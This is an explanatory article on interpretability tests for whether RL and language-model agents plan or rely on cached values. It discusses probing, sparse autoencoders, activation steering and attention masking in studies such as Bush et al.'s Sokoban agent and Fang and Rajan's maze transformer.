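This isn't yet evidence of planning, because an agent with a stored response for every position also acts predictably. Bush and colleagues therefore looked at how the decoded routes developed. In 1,000 episodes, they held the agent still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The decoded routes matched its later behaviour increasingly well over these rounds.

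In one set of puzzles, the tempting first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half the puzzles when the corridor was two squares long, two extra steps when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. The decoded route grew backward from the far end, and the agent dropped the tempting push once the route reached the corridor's entrance.

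Other examples show the agent revising its plans. It sometimes planned to push two boxes to the same target and then reassigned one. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, it found another way round. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, however, it sometimes kept to its longer route. Bush and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative, and selected examples can't show how often such revisions occur.

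The third part tests whether the agent acts on the plans. For each answer *k*, the probe has a weight vector w_k, and the researchers added it to the agent's numbers for a chosen square:

g′ = g + w_k

They used levels in which the agent, or a box, could take either a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. They added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added vectors of similar size from probes with random weights. The table gives the percentage of successes in 200 levels of each kind.

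| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and for the agent's own route their success varied widely from one vector to another, with standard deviations above 30 points. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can steer the agent away from it. The result for boxes in layer 3, 80.6 per cent against 4.1, is therefore much stronger evidence than the layer 1 result, 56.2 against 31.5.

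In a further experiment, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels that the agent never solved without extra time to think. Adding a direction vector at the entrance to a corridor, or at the box beside it, enabled the agent to solve levels it would otherwise have failed. This result is harder to explain as disturbance, because random damage rarely helps an agent solve a puzzle.

For an agent with an external memory, the test would also need to show when the agent made the plan. If a linear probe can decode the whole route from a stored entry before the agent retrieves that entry, the agent probably planned the route earlier and is now looking it up. If the entries contain only transitions, and the route becomes decodable over several rounds of computation after retrieval, the agent is more likely planning as it chooses.

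### Error signals in Llama

To use a probe, a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks a network's activity into features without labels, and the researcher works out afterwards what they represent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) used this method on Llama 3 70B, whose external memory was the experience in its context.

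They looked for the temporal-difference error, the correction in square brackets in the Q-learning rule. If Llama computes these errors as it reads, it may be learning cached values from its context, even though its weights are fixed.

Each of Llama's 80 blocks passes on 8,192 numbers per token, and a single number usually contributes to several features. Suppose one number is P + Q and another is P − Q, where P and Q are the strengths of two features. When only the first feature is active, with a strength of 3, the numbers are 3 and 3. When only the second is active, with the same strength, they are 3 and −3. The first number is 3 in both cases, so we can't tell from it alone which feature is active.

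The autoencoder turns the vector *h* into a list of feature strengths *z* and then rebuilds *h* from the list:

z = ReLU(f(h))

h̃ = g(z)

loss = ‖h − h̃‖² + β‖z‖₁²

Here *f* and *g* are trained layers, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, weighted by β. Training therefore favours a description with few active features. For example, rebuilding (3, 3) from P alone takes a total strength of 3, whereas using a separate feature for each number would take 6.

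Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each block and each task. They then calculated the errors a Q-learning agent would make and looked for the features most strongly correlated with those errors. Picking the best of many features tends to select chance matches, so they also disabled the features they found.

The first task was a version of the two-step task in which each choice always had the same result. Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes and often learned the best choices, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. A Q-learning model fitted Llama's choices better than a model based only on immediate rewards, scoring 2,729 against 2,864 (lower is better). A model that repeated past choices scored 5,745, worse than guessing. None of the three models used planning, so the comparison doesn't rule out that Llama planned.

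The best feature, in block 34, correlated at 0.58 with the error, so it accounted for about a third of the error's variation. Setting this feature to 0 made Llama play worse and less like a Q-learning agent. Disabling the feature least correlated with the error in the same block did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning. This is a useful control because both interventions replace Llama's activity with the autoencoder's imperfect copy.

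In the second task, Llama read the moves of Q-learning agents in a five-by-five grid and predicted their next moves. It predicted better when the text contained the agents' true rewards than when it contained random ones. Disabling four error features, each in a different block, clearly reduced its accuracy, while disabling features unrelated to the error had little effect. This task is weaker evidence about how Llama makes its own choices, since it might represent an agent's errors only to predict that agent.

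The third task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of 401 place names from a random walk through a network of three communities, each with five places, and predicted each next place. The same kind of error can train a successor representation, which predicts future places instead of reward. Llama's features correlated more strongly with a successor representation (at most 0.62) than with a table of single-step transitions (at most 0.49). They also correlated much more strongly with the error used to learn a successor representation (0.60) than with a measure of surprise based on the transition table (0.18).

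Disabling the strongest error feature, in block 64, reduced the accuracy of Llama's predictions from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. Since the walk was random and most places had about four neighbours, even a perfect model would be right about a quarter of the time. Guessing among all 15 places would be right 6.7 per cent of the time, so disabling the feature removed roughly three tenths of Llama's advantage over guessing.

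In later blocks, the match to the successor representation also fell, but the error signal soon recovered. These blocks may have recomputed the signal from the context, too late to repair the predictions. Or the recovered features may correlate with the error but play no part in the predictions.

These 2024 results come from one model, and the autoencoders work only for the task they were trained on. Demircan and colleagues did not determine how Llama computes the error or whether other language models do the same. Later work has looked for action values in other models and found that an agent may not act on them.

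### Values that don't determine the choice

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B as agents in five-by-five grids. The agent sees only the four cells next to it, but its prompt includes the goal's location and a written map, to which software adds every cell the agent has seen. The agents often went back and forth between the same cells. Qwen 7B reached the goal on 12.6 per cent of the grids, GPT-OSS on 54.6 per cent and Qwen 32B on 58.1 per cent.

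The researchers trained a linear probe on the model's state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For each of the four moves, the probe estimated the remaining distance to the goal on the map known so far, treating unseen cells as free. They used 1,200 maps for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. The probe ranked the moves well even where a known obstacle forced a detour and the distance ignoring obstacles favored the wrong move.

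They ran a similar test in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the value of clicking on a product was the average reward over 40 sampled continuations. The table shows how often the agent made the worse choice, and how often it did so even though the probe had identified the better one.

| Model and task | Agent wrong | Agent wrong, probe right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, grid | 58.6% | 58.3% |
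| GPT-OSS, grid | 37.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 32B, grid | 35.8% | 34.2% |
| Qwen 7B, WebShop | 51.3% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS, WebShop | 44.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen 32B, WebShop | 50.1% | 39.8% |

In the grid, the probe was right nearly every time the agent was wrong. Luo and colleagues conclude that the agents represent the values of their actions but do not reliably use those values.

However, the probe had been trained on the correct distances for 1,200 maps, and the agents had not. Other probes could use the same hidden state to decode the map of seen cells (about 98 per cent of cells correct for Qwen 32B) and the distance from every cell to the goal. As in the corridor, it is hard to tell which of these the model had computed and which the probes had derived. The map result is particularly weak because the map was already in the prompt. The baselines were simple rules, such as the distance without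 obstacles. A probe trained on the text of the prompt, or on an untrained network, would show more clearly how much the models had computed.

If a model's hidden state contains the values it uses to choose, changing those values should change its choice. Luo and colleagues first edited the hidden state along the direction used by the probe to decode values. The decoded values changed, but the models' preferences hardly did.

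This can happen when a value affects several units, and the probe and the later layers read different ones. Suppose that whenever going left becomes better, units 1 and 2 both rise by 1. The probe puts all its weight on unit 1 because that unit is less noisy, but later layers read only unit 2. Raising unit 1 alone then changes only the probe's estimate. Raising both units, as a real change in value would, also changes the choice.

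The second method, Natural Value Transport, imitates such natural changes. In the grid, the researchers compared pairs of prompts that were identical except that one cell was free in one and blocked in the other. For each pair they measured the change in the decoded values, Δv, and the change in the hidden state, Δh, and then found the matrix *B* that best predicts one from the other:

Δh ≈ BΔv

To make an action look better by a chosen amount δv, the researchers added Bδv to the hidden state. In the later layers, these edits shifted preferences towards the action the probe favoured, and did so more consistently than edits along the probe's direction. Edits of the same size in random directions, or from a matrix with its matches shuffled, didn't produce this pattern consistently.

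They then used the probe to choose which action to favour and applied the edits as the agents moved. On 100 new grid maps, the success rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent for Qwen 7B, from 58 to 64 for GPT-OSS and from 59 to 68 for Qwen 32B. Some of this gain may have come from the software, which also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the board with the probe's highest-rated legal move. In WebShop, average reward rose by between 0.03 and 0.09. The improvement shows that the edits can control the agents, but not that the agents normally choose by these values.

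### Presence and use

A probe can show that information is present in an agent's state. To show that the agent uses it, a researcher has to change the information and find that the agent's choices shift in the predicted direction. Many decoding studies use only the probe.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* decoded maps and plans from GPT-OSS-20B in grids of up to 15 by 15 cells. The model could see the whole grid, so it didn't need a memory. Probes recovered 75 per cent of the map before the model wrote out its reasoning and 60 per cent afterwards. After the reasoning, the next move was easier to decode (54 per cent, up from 40), but sequences of four moves were slightly harder (9 per cent, down from 13). These changes would make sense if the model stops representing the wider grid once it has settled on a move.

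Fifty-eight per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests that the model's internal map was wrong, whereas Luo and colleagues found that the same model chose badly despite correct values. The probes may explain the difference. A linear probe recovered only about 39 per cent of the larger maps, so the researchers used a nonlinear one, which rarely found walls. If the model represented a wall that the probe missed, a badly chosen move into that wall would look like a sensible move on a mistaken map. Distinguishing the two would require an intervention on the decoded map.

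Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained a recurrent agent with no separate memory store to find food and water in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. They could decode its past and future positions from its internal state, up to 50 to 100 steps away, and they interpret this as evidence of memory and planning. But if an agent always walks from the lake to the nearest food, its future position is also predictable, even if it never compares alternatives.

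The position signal also depended on an additional training task, in which the agent had to report its own position. Without that task, the decoding fell to chance and the agent did worse in large landscapes, which suggests that position matters there. Changing the decoded position in a trained agent would give stronger evidence, because changing an agent's training affects everything it learns.

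In *The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and Spranger (2021) did intervene on an agent with an external memory, the episodic LSTM. They trained it on a simple game. In each episode the agent sees the same two objects six times, and one of them always brings a reward. If the same task comes back later, a cue retrieves the working state from the earlier episode.

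A gate controls how much of this state returns, and its value for each unit became nearly fixed. About a quarter of the units were almost fully open (0.9 or more) and about 30 per cent were almost closed (below 0.1). The researchers call the open units episodic and the closed ones abstract. This pattern may also explain why the average gate value in the episodic two-step task hardly differed between right and wrong choices.

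When AlKhamissi and colleagues set the units that were most open to zero, the agent's success on the first trial of a familiar task fell by 30 per cent, but it still found the starting position about as quickly as before. Removing the more closed units made it slower to find the starting position and gradually reduced its success. The agent therefore needs the open units in order to benefit from its memory. The experiment doesn't show what those units hold. They could hold a value for each object, a record of which object won, or a tendency to turn towards that object, and the agent would choose the same object in every case.

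### How an intervention can mislead

An edit can change the agent's choice as predicted but for the wrong reason. The result also depends on the edit's strength. Bush and colleagues found that weak edits had little effect, while edits that were too strong made the agent less likely to follow the intended route, probably because they pushed its activity outside the normal range. Editing more squares along the long route made weak edits more effective but strong edits less effective. A researcher who tests only one strength could easily miss a real effect.

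An edit may also succeed by making one option look worse rather than making another look better. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors on the short route and kept only the direction vectors, their edits succeeded less often, especially for the agent's own route. Testing edits in both directions helps. If adding a vector moves the agent from left to right, subtracting it should move another copy from right to left. General disturbance is unlikely to produce both changes.

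An edit can also change something that is only correlated with the decoded quantity. In WebShop, Luo and colleagues learned their edits from the differences between better and worse products. Better products usually match the shopper's request more closely, so the edits may make a product look like a better match without changing any estimate of future reward.

The edit may even change the answer directly. A language model usually becomes more likely to name an action when that action becomes more valuable, so a direction learned from natural changes in value may also make the model more likely to output the action's name. The edits in *Represented but Not Used* worked best in later layers, close to the output, and in the grid they acted on the token from which the model produces its move. This explanation would also fit the shuffled control, because shuffling removes the direction's effect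 on the name along with the value.

Testing the same edit in several situations can separate these possibilities. In the building with the hall, east leads to the junction and west leads to a closet with a reward of 5. Suppose a researcher finds a direction for the reward in room X and edits the agent's state so that the decoded reward falls from 10 to 0. The agent now outputs "right" at the junction, as predicted. The researcher then repeats the edit in the hall and at the junction with the doors renamed 1 (left) and 2 (right).

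| What the edit really changed | Junction | Hall | Junction with numbered doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward in a map that the agent plans with | Right | West | 2 |
| The cached value of going left at the junction | Right | East | 2 |
| The tendency to say "right" | Right | East | 1 |

Only the first edit should change the choice in the hall. After that edit, a planner would prefer the closet, but an agent with cached values would still go east. The numbered doors make it possible to detect the edit that affects only the word.

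An edit with no effect can also mislead. The agent may have a second copy of the information, or may compute it again, as Llama's later blocks possibly did with the error signal. The edit may also be along a direction that the probe reads but the rest of the network doesn't use. Before concluding that an agent doesn't use a decoded value, a researcher should try several layers and strengths, and also change the situation so that the value changes naturally. If the agent's choice follows the natural change but not the edit, the edit probably missed the part of the agent's state that affects the choice.

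## A full diagnosis of a transformer that learns mazes from context

Most researchers apply only one or two of these tests to an agent. In *From memories to maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) applied nearly the whole sequence to a small transformer. They measured how well it found rewards in new mazes, tried to decode values from it, traced its choices back to particular memories, hid some of those memories, and proposed an algorithm for each kind of maze. They concluded that the agent computes intermediate results, stores them alongside its memories and reads them when it chooses, and that this is neither standard model-free control nor standard model-based planning.

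### The mazes and the training

The transformer has three layers. Its external memory is the record of past transitions from the current maze, which is held in its context. It takes this record and the agent's current state as input and outputs an action. It learns about each maze from these transitions, without any change to its weights.

Fang and Rajan trained the network by supervised learning, in which each input comes with the correct answer, here the optimal action, and training makes that answer more likely. The network learned to imitate optimal choices, and rewards mattered only as information in its context about where the goal was. This training doesn't favour any particular method. A network could match the correct answers by searching for a route, by computing values, or by any shortcut that works in the mazes it sees.

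One kind of maze was a 5 × 5 grid of squares. The other was a tree of 127 places in seven layers, where each place above the bottom layer leads down to two more. In the grid, many routes connect two squares, and the straight-line direction to the goal is a good guide. In the tree, only one route connects two places unless the agent doubles back, and two places drawn side by side in the bottom layer can be 12 moves apart.

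### One reward, then shortcuts

After finding the reward once, the agent earned close to the maximum return. It also took shortcuts in over 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent by chance. Shortcuts can be tested only in the grids, because a tree has only one route between any two points.

Ordinary Q-learning can't improve this quickly, because each trip extends its values only one step further back from the reward. With the reward at the bottom of the tree, six moves from the top, the value at the top wouldn't change until the sixth trip. An episodic controller would do better because it could repeat the successful route immediately, but it would also repeat any detours and wouldn't find a shortcut.

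That leaves planning as the obvious explanation, and Ritter and colleagues reasoned similarly from choices when they called their episodic LSTM model-based. But a transformer can read all its stored transitions at once, so it might compute good values within a single pass through the network. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, showed that a simplified transformer can carry out SARSA in its context. SARSA is a close relative of Q-learning that corrects each value using the next action the agent actually takes. Wang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that when transformers are trained to estimate how much reward a policy will earn, one of the optimal solutions can learn values from its context using temporal-difference errors.

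These proofs show what a transformer can do, though Fang and Rajan's network was trained differently. They are still a reason to check for values before concluding that a fast learner plans.

### Values that fit the wrong distance

Fang and Rajan tried to decode the value of each state from the network. In the grids, the decoded values followed the straight-line distance to the reward better than the number of actions needed to reach it.

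The two distances are easy to confuse in a small grid. They are equal along a row or column, and with moves in four directions the number of actions is never more than about 1.41 times the straight-line distance. They can still rank squares differently. Suppose the reward is in a corner, reaching it earns 10, and the discount factor is 0.9:

| Position relative to the reward | Actions needed | True value | Straight-line distance |
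|---|---|---|---|
| 4 squares along the edge | 4 | 7.29 | 4.00 |
| 2 squares across, 3 up | 5 | 6.56 | 3.61 |

The true value is higher for the square on the edge, but a signal based on straight-line distance would be higher for the other one. An agent that used this signal could still choose perfectly, because in an open grid the move that brings it closest to the reward in a straight line also reduces the number of remaining actions by one. Good choices are therefore no evidence that the agent has the right values.

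In the trees, the decoded values were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward. If the reward is at the bottom, six of the 127 places are within three steps, including the rewarded place. An agent that chooses by cached values needs them most at the top, where one wrong turn leads into the half of the maze without the reward. But this agent chose well from places where no reliable value could be decoded.

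The two results together make a complete table of action values an unlikely explanation. In the grids, the decoded signal has the wrong shape for such a table, and in the trees it fades out long before the agent stops making good choices. A failed decoder can't prove that a value is absent, though, since the network may hold it in a form the decoder can't read.

### Tracing a choice with integrated gradients

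Fang and Rajan then used integrated gradients to find out which memories affected a choice. This method, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), divides the credit for a network's output among its inputs.

A gradient measures how much the output changes when one input changes slightly, so it can miss inputs that matter. Suppose an output rises with its input from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, but removing the input would lower the output from 1 to 0.

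Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moving gradually to the real input. The credit for input *i* is

credit_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

where *F* is the output, *x* is the real input, *x'* is the baseline, and α goes from 0 to 1. In the example, the baseline is 0 and the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In practice, researchers add up the gradients at between 20 and 300 points along the path. The credits should sum to the difference between the output at the real input and at the baseline, which gives a simple check on the calculation.

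For a maze agent, *F* can be the score of the action it chose, and the inputs are the parts of its stored transitions. Fang and Rajan found no dependence on the intermediate states along the route to the reward. If the agent traced that route before moving, one might expect the transitions along it to receive much of the credit.

This result is weaker than it looks because their baseline blanked only the actions in the stored transitions and left everything else in place. An input that is the same in the baseline always gets a credit of 0, because the first factor in the formula is 0. The two-room example shows what this can hide. Let x₁ be 1 if the agent knows that left leads to room X, let x₂ be 1 if it knows that X holds 10, and let its preference for left be x₁ × x₂, so that it needs both facts:

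| Baseline | Credit for "left leads to X" | Credit for "X holds 10" |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts blank | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only "left leads to X" blank | 1 | 0 |

The agent is the same in both rows and needs the reward fact just as much, but the method can't detect this need with the second baseline.

A real planner could also get a low score for the middle of its route. In the building with the hall, a planner has to know that the junction leads to room X before it will go east, but it doesn't need to know that the door to X is on the left until it reaches the junction. So blanking the word "left" in that memory wouldn't change its choice in the hall. Sundararajan and colleagues also note that their method doesn't show how inputs interact or what logic a network follows, and planning from a map depends entirely on combining inputs.

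### Hiding the middle of the route

Attention masking is a better test here because it hides a whole transition, including the states and the reward. The researcher sets the attention weight of chosen memories to 0 and lets the agent choose again. Suppose the agent is at the top of the tree and the reward is six moves below. A search that moves one transition at a time from the agent's position would fail to reach the reward if the memories of the states in between were hidden. Fang and Rajan's agent did not need those memories to choose correctly.

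This counts against the most familiar picture of planning, in which the agent stands at a junction and imagines each step to the goal. The strength of this evidence is hard to judge because Fang and Rajan plot most of their effect sizes without stating the numbers.

Masking a stored transition also has a narrower effect than deleting it. The mask can stop the position that produces the action from attending to the transition, but in earlier layers the stored transitions can still attend to one another. By the time the agent reads the memory for "top, left", that entry may already contain the information that the reward lies somewhere down the left branch. Masking the places in between would then not remove that information. Fang and Rajan propose a very similar mechanism for the trees.

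### A direction in the grids

For the grids, they propose that the agent computes the angle from its current position to the goal and moves in roughly that direction. To do this, it has to place the squares in a common space, which it can learn to do from its stored transitions. If going right from one square leads to another, the second square belongs one unit to the right of the first. With enough of these relations, the agent can work out the position of every square it has visited.

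Suppose the agent is at (1, 1) and the reward is at (4, 2). The difference is (3, 1), an angle of about 18 degrees above horizontal, so the best of the four moves is to go right. The agent can compute this from the two positions, without any information about the squares in between. The same method explains the shortcuts, because the direction to the goal doesn't depend on the agent's earlier route.

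It is harder to say whether this is planning. Write *d* for the difference between the agent's position and the goal, and *a* for a move of one unit. The squared distance left after the move is

‖d − a‖² = ‖d‖² − 2(d · a) + 1

Only the middle term depends on the move, so the move that points most directly toward the goal also leaves the smallest distance. With *d* = (3, 1), going right leaves a squared distance of 10 − 6 + 1 = 5, and going up leaves 10 − 2 + 1 = 9. An agent that computes an angle will therefore always agree with an agent that predicts where each move would take it and compares the resulting distances. The second agent uses a simple form of model-based planning. The two agents compute their choices differently, but no record of those choices in an open grid could distinguish them.

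A test with a wall would distinguish both from an agent that searches for a route. If the agent's memory showed that a wall blocked the direct way, an agent that searches would go around it, while one that follows the angle would keep trying to move through it. The result would apply only to this network, because training on grids with walls might well have produced a different algorithm.

### Marks in the trees

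Fang and Rajan propose that in a tree, where direction helps little, the network marks the stored transitions on the path from the root (the top) to the reward.

A tree with three layers shows how this could work. The root leads left to A and right to B. A leads left to C and right to D, B leads to E and F, and the reward is at D. The network first marks the rewarded transition, "A, right, D". That transition starts at A, so the network next finds the transition that ends at A, "root, left, A", and marks that too. The marking stops there because the path has reached the root.

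The agent can choose the best move from anywhere in this tree with those two marks and one rule, which is to go up if no marked transition starts at the current place:

| Current place | Marked transition that starts there | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Root, left, A | Left |
| A | A, right, D | Right |
| B | None | Up |
| C | None | Up |
| E or F | None | Up |

Going up is always right for an agent off the path to the reward, because the reward isn't in its branch. If the reward were at the bottom of the full maze, the agent would need to mark six of the 126 downward transitions. It would need no values, and to choose a move it would only have to read the transitions that start at its current location. This fits the decoding and masking results well.

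If each layer added a single transition to the chain, a three-layer network could link only three of the six. If each layer instead joined two pieces of equal length, the pieces could cover two, four and then eight transitions. The network might also have some other way to recognise which branch a place belongs to, without linking every step.

### Keeping only the selected memories

Masking a memory tests whether it is necessary for a choice. Fang and Rajan also tested whether selected memories are sufficient, by restricting the network's attention to those memories and checking what it could still do. They present this as support for their account.

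Hiding one memory entry and hiding everything except that entry can give different answers when the memory contains duplicates. If the agent had stored "root, left, A" twice, hiding one copy would change nothing, and it would be wrong to conclude that the agent doesn't use this transition. Keeping one copy and hiding everything else would show that the transition is enough.

The layer where the attention restriction begins matters most for the question of planning. If it begins in the first layer, the network can attend only to the six transitions on the path throughout. A correct choice would then show that those raw transitions are sufficient, but the researcher has already solved much of the problem by selecting them. If the restriction begins in the last layer, the memories have already exchanged information. A correct choice would then show that the selected positions contain enough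 information, some of which may have come from transitions that are now hidden. Comparing the two versions layer by layer would show when the useful information arrives.

A further test would replace the contents of the memories. A researcher could give the network two contexts with the same tree, one with a reward on the left of the root and one with a reward on the right. The researcher would then copy the middle layer's output activations at the memory positions from the second run into the first. If the agent at the root now went right, the marks at those positions would be controlling the choice.

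### Search from the goal in a related transformer

It is easier to judge whether marking a path counts as planning by comparison with a network whose computation researchers have traced in more detail. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The network reads a shuffled list of connections, a goal and a root, and must write out the path from the root to the goal. It solved 99.7 per cent of 15,000 trees that it hadn't seen in training.

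The transformer's first layer combines the two ends of each connection in one position. A linear probe for the complete connection scored 0.11 before this layer and 1.00 after it. The network then copies the goal to the position where it will write its answer. In each later layer, an attention head finds the connection that ends at the current node and copies the node at its start, which moves the search one level up the tree. With six layers, the network can climb at most five levels before it writes the next node.

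Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by replacing each head's output with its output on a different tree. They chose trees that had the same node at the level that the head was supposed to have reached. If the explanation is right, the exchange should do no harm. They measured the share of performance that survived:

share = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

Here the three values of *L* are the losses, or prediction errors, after the exchange, for a network that guesses, and for the intact network. If these were 0.2, 3 and 0.1, the share would be (3 − 0.2)/(3 − 0.1) = 2.8/2.9, or about 97 per cent. For paths of up to five steps, the actual share was close to 100 per cent.

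For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these pieces of path at positions in the context that it no longer needs, and joins them to the main path later. A probe could decode the stored pieces with an F1 score of about 93 per cent. Replacing them with pieces from other trees had no effect on paths of up to four steps and very little at five, but clearly changed the predictions for longer ones. For these longer paths, the network also favoured children of the current node that had children of their own, as a simple fallback heuristic.

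Brinkmann and colleagues call the main method backward chaining, a standard search method in symbolic AI. Much of it happens at the position that produces the answer, after the network has read the goal and the root. Fang and Rajan's tree agent is supposed to link transitions in a similar way but keep the path at the positions of its memories. Both networks compute something that no single stored connection contains.

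*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a third arrangement. A one-layer transformer writes the path from the goal to the root one node at a time, each time attending to the parent of the node it has just written. It then writes the path in reverse, from root to goal. The intermediate results are readable in the text.

### Neither model-free nor model-based?

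Fang and Rajan have good evidence that, at the last step, the agent doesn't seem to compare accurate long-run values or follow the route forward through each intermediate state. If model-free control means a table of values and model-based planning means a forward search at the moment of choice, then "neither" is a fair description.

Those meanings are narrow, and the tree algorithm fits a wider one. The stored transitions are a model of the maze. The algorithm links them backwards from the reward to find which actions lead there, then uses the result to choose an action. Prioritized sweeping divides the work similarly, except that it stores values where this network would store marks. Both are planning by van Hasselt and colleagues' definition. The network never compares several complete routes, but a tree has only one route to the reward.

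It is also unclear how much earlier this planning happens. If the memory positions can't read the agent's current state, their marks are the same wherever the agent stands, and a program could compute them once and reuse them for every later move. The agent would then plan when its memory changes and look up the result when it acts. But if the program reruns the whole network before each move, it also repeats the linking, and the planning would be earlier only in the sense that it happens in an earlier layer of the same computation. The same is true of Episodic Planning Networks, which Ritter and colleagues built specifically to plan.

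The marks are activations, so the external memory still holds only transitions. Fang and Rajan say that the network caches intermediate computations in its memory tokens, which is accurate but easy to misread as a claim that the agent writes them into its external memory.

The grid algorithm is harder to fit into any two-way classification. It uses a map to choose a direction, which is much more than repeating a learned response, but it predicts no route and would fail in simple situations that a route planner could handle. The most precise description the evidence allows is probably that it uses a map without searching it.

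### How far the result extends

The main results come from the best of five training runs, which differed in their random starting points. Studying the best run is a reasonable way to find out how a successful network works, but the other four may have learned something else. The algorithm would look like a natural solution to the task if all five showed the same marks in the trees, and more like an accident of training if only one did.

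Fang and Rajan also studied only one architecture and one kind of training. An agent that had to earn its own rewards would choose which parts of the maze to explore, and might learn values that a network trained on correct answers doesn't need. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) show that the training task can change how a model navigates. They trained GPT-2 models, which are also transformers, to navigate grids. A model that learned to predict random walks developed a map-like representation of space. Models that learned to produce shortest paths used a different algorithm, which Baumgartner and colleagues consider closer to task-specific heuristics.

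No one appears to have published a replication of Fang and Rajan's study or a reply to it. The claim that most needs a test by intervention may be that the transformer has an internal map of the grids. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports such a test for a transformer trained on random taxi rides through Manhattan. Earlier researchers had tried to reconstruct that network's map from its outputs. The result looked little like the real streets, although 99 per cent of the network's turns were legal. The later analysis found a highly accurate map inside the network, and targeted changes to the network's internal state showed that it used this map to navigate. A similar edit in a 5 × 5 grid could move the decoded position of the reward from the agent's right to its left. If the agent then turned round, that would support the angle algorithm much more directly than the decoder can.

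## When different mechanisms predict the same results

Two different computations can produce identical choices, as with the agent that follows the angle to its goal in an open grid. The same problem arises with every planner. For any finite set of histories, an agent could in principle store the planner's choice for each history in a table and match the planner exactly by looking up its choices.

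### How large the table has to be

The table needs an entry for each combination of place, goal and map. With n places, the agent can start from any of them and have any of the other n − 1 as its goal. One map therefore takes n(n − 1) entries, and m maps take mn(n − 1).

| Environment | Maps | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Junction and two rooms | 1 | 6 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 1 | 600 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 1,000 | 600,000 |
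| 5 × 5 grid | Every arrangement of walls | 6.6 × 10¹⁴ |

The grid has 40 gaps between neighbouring squares where a wall could go, so there are 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) arrangements, some of which seal off part of the grid. Each entry names one of four moves and takes two bits, so the full table would fill about 165 terabytes. A planner needs only 40 bits for the walls of the current map, plus a program that stays the same for every map.

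No experiment covers that many cases, though. After 10,000 test choices, a table of 2,500 bytes can reproduce every choice the agent made. But the agent must have had the right entries before the researcher chose the tests, so a stored table is a less plausible explanation when the tests use new combinations.

Suppose the agent trained on 1,000 arrangements of walls, and the researcher draws new ones at random. The chance that a new arrangement was among the 1,000 is about one in a billion. An agent with no entry for it could guess, but the probability of picking the right one of four moves 20 times in a row is about 10⁻¹². The agent could also use the entry for the most similar arrangement, much as NEC does with similar screens. This would often work, because a single wall usually doesn't affect the best move. A harder test uses pairs of arrangements that differ by one wall but have different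 best moves.

Memory size is another constraint. A network with a million 32-bit weights can store at most 32 million bits, enough for 16 million two-bit entries. If it chooses well across all the arrangements, it must be using regularities in the table. It could do this with a procedure for finding routes, in which case it would be planning. But following the angle to the goal also takes little memory and is often right, so a memory limit can rule out the full table but not every simple rule.

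Computation time gives similar evidence. A lookup takes about as long for a distant goal as for a near one, while planning usually takes longer as the route gets longer. The Sokoban network needed more time for longer corridors, which supports planning but isn't proof, since a program that reads through a long list of entries can also be slow.

### Recovering a model from choices

Even when an agent's choices can't show whether it plans or acts from stored values, they may show what it knows about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an approximate model of the environment can be recovered from the choices of a capable enough agent.

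They assume an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and always takes the same action given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching room X and then returning to the junction, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

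|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with a probability of 0.7 and a perfect agent, the maximum error is about 0.20 at depth 11 and 0.065 at depth 101. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the maximum error at depth 101 rises to 0.092.

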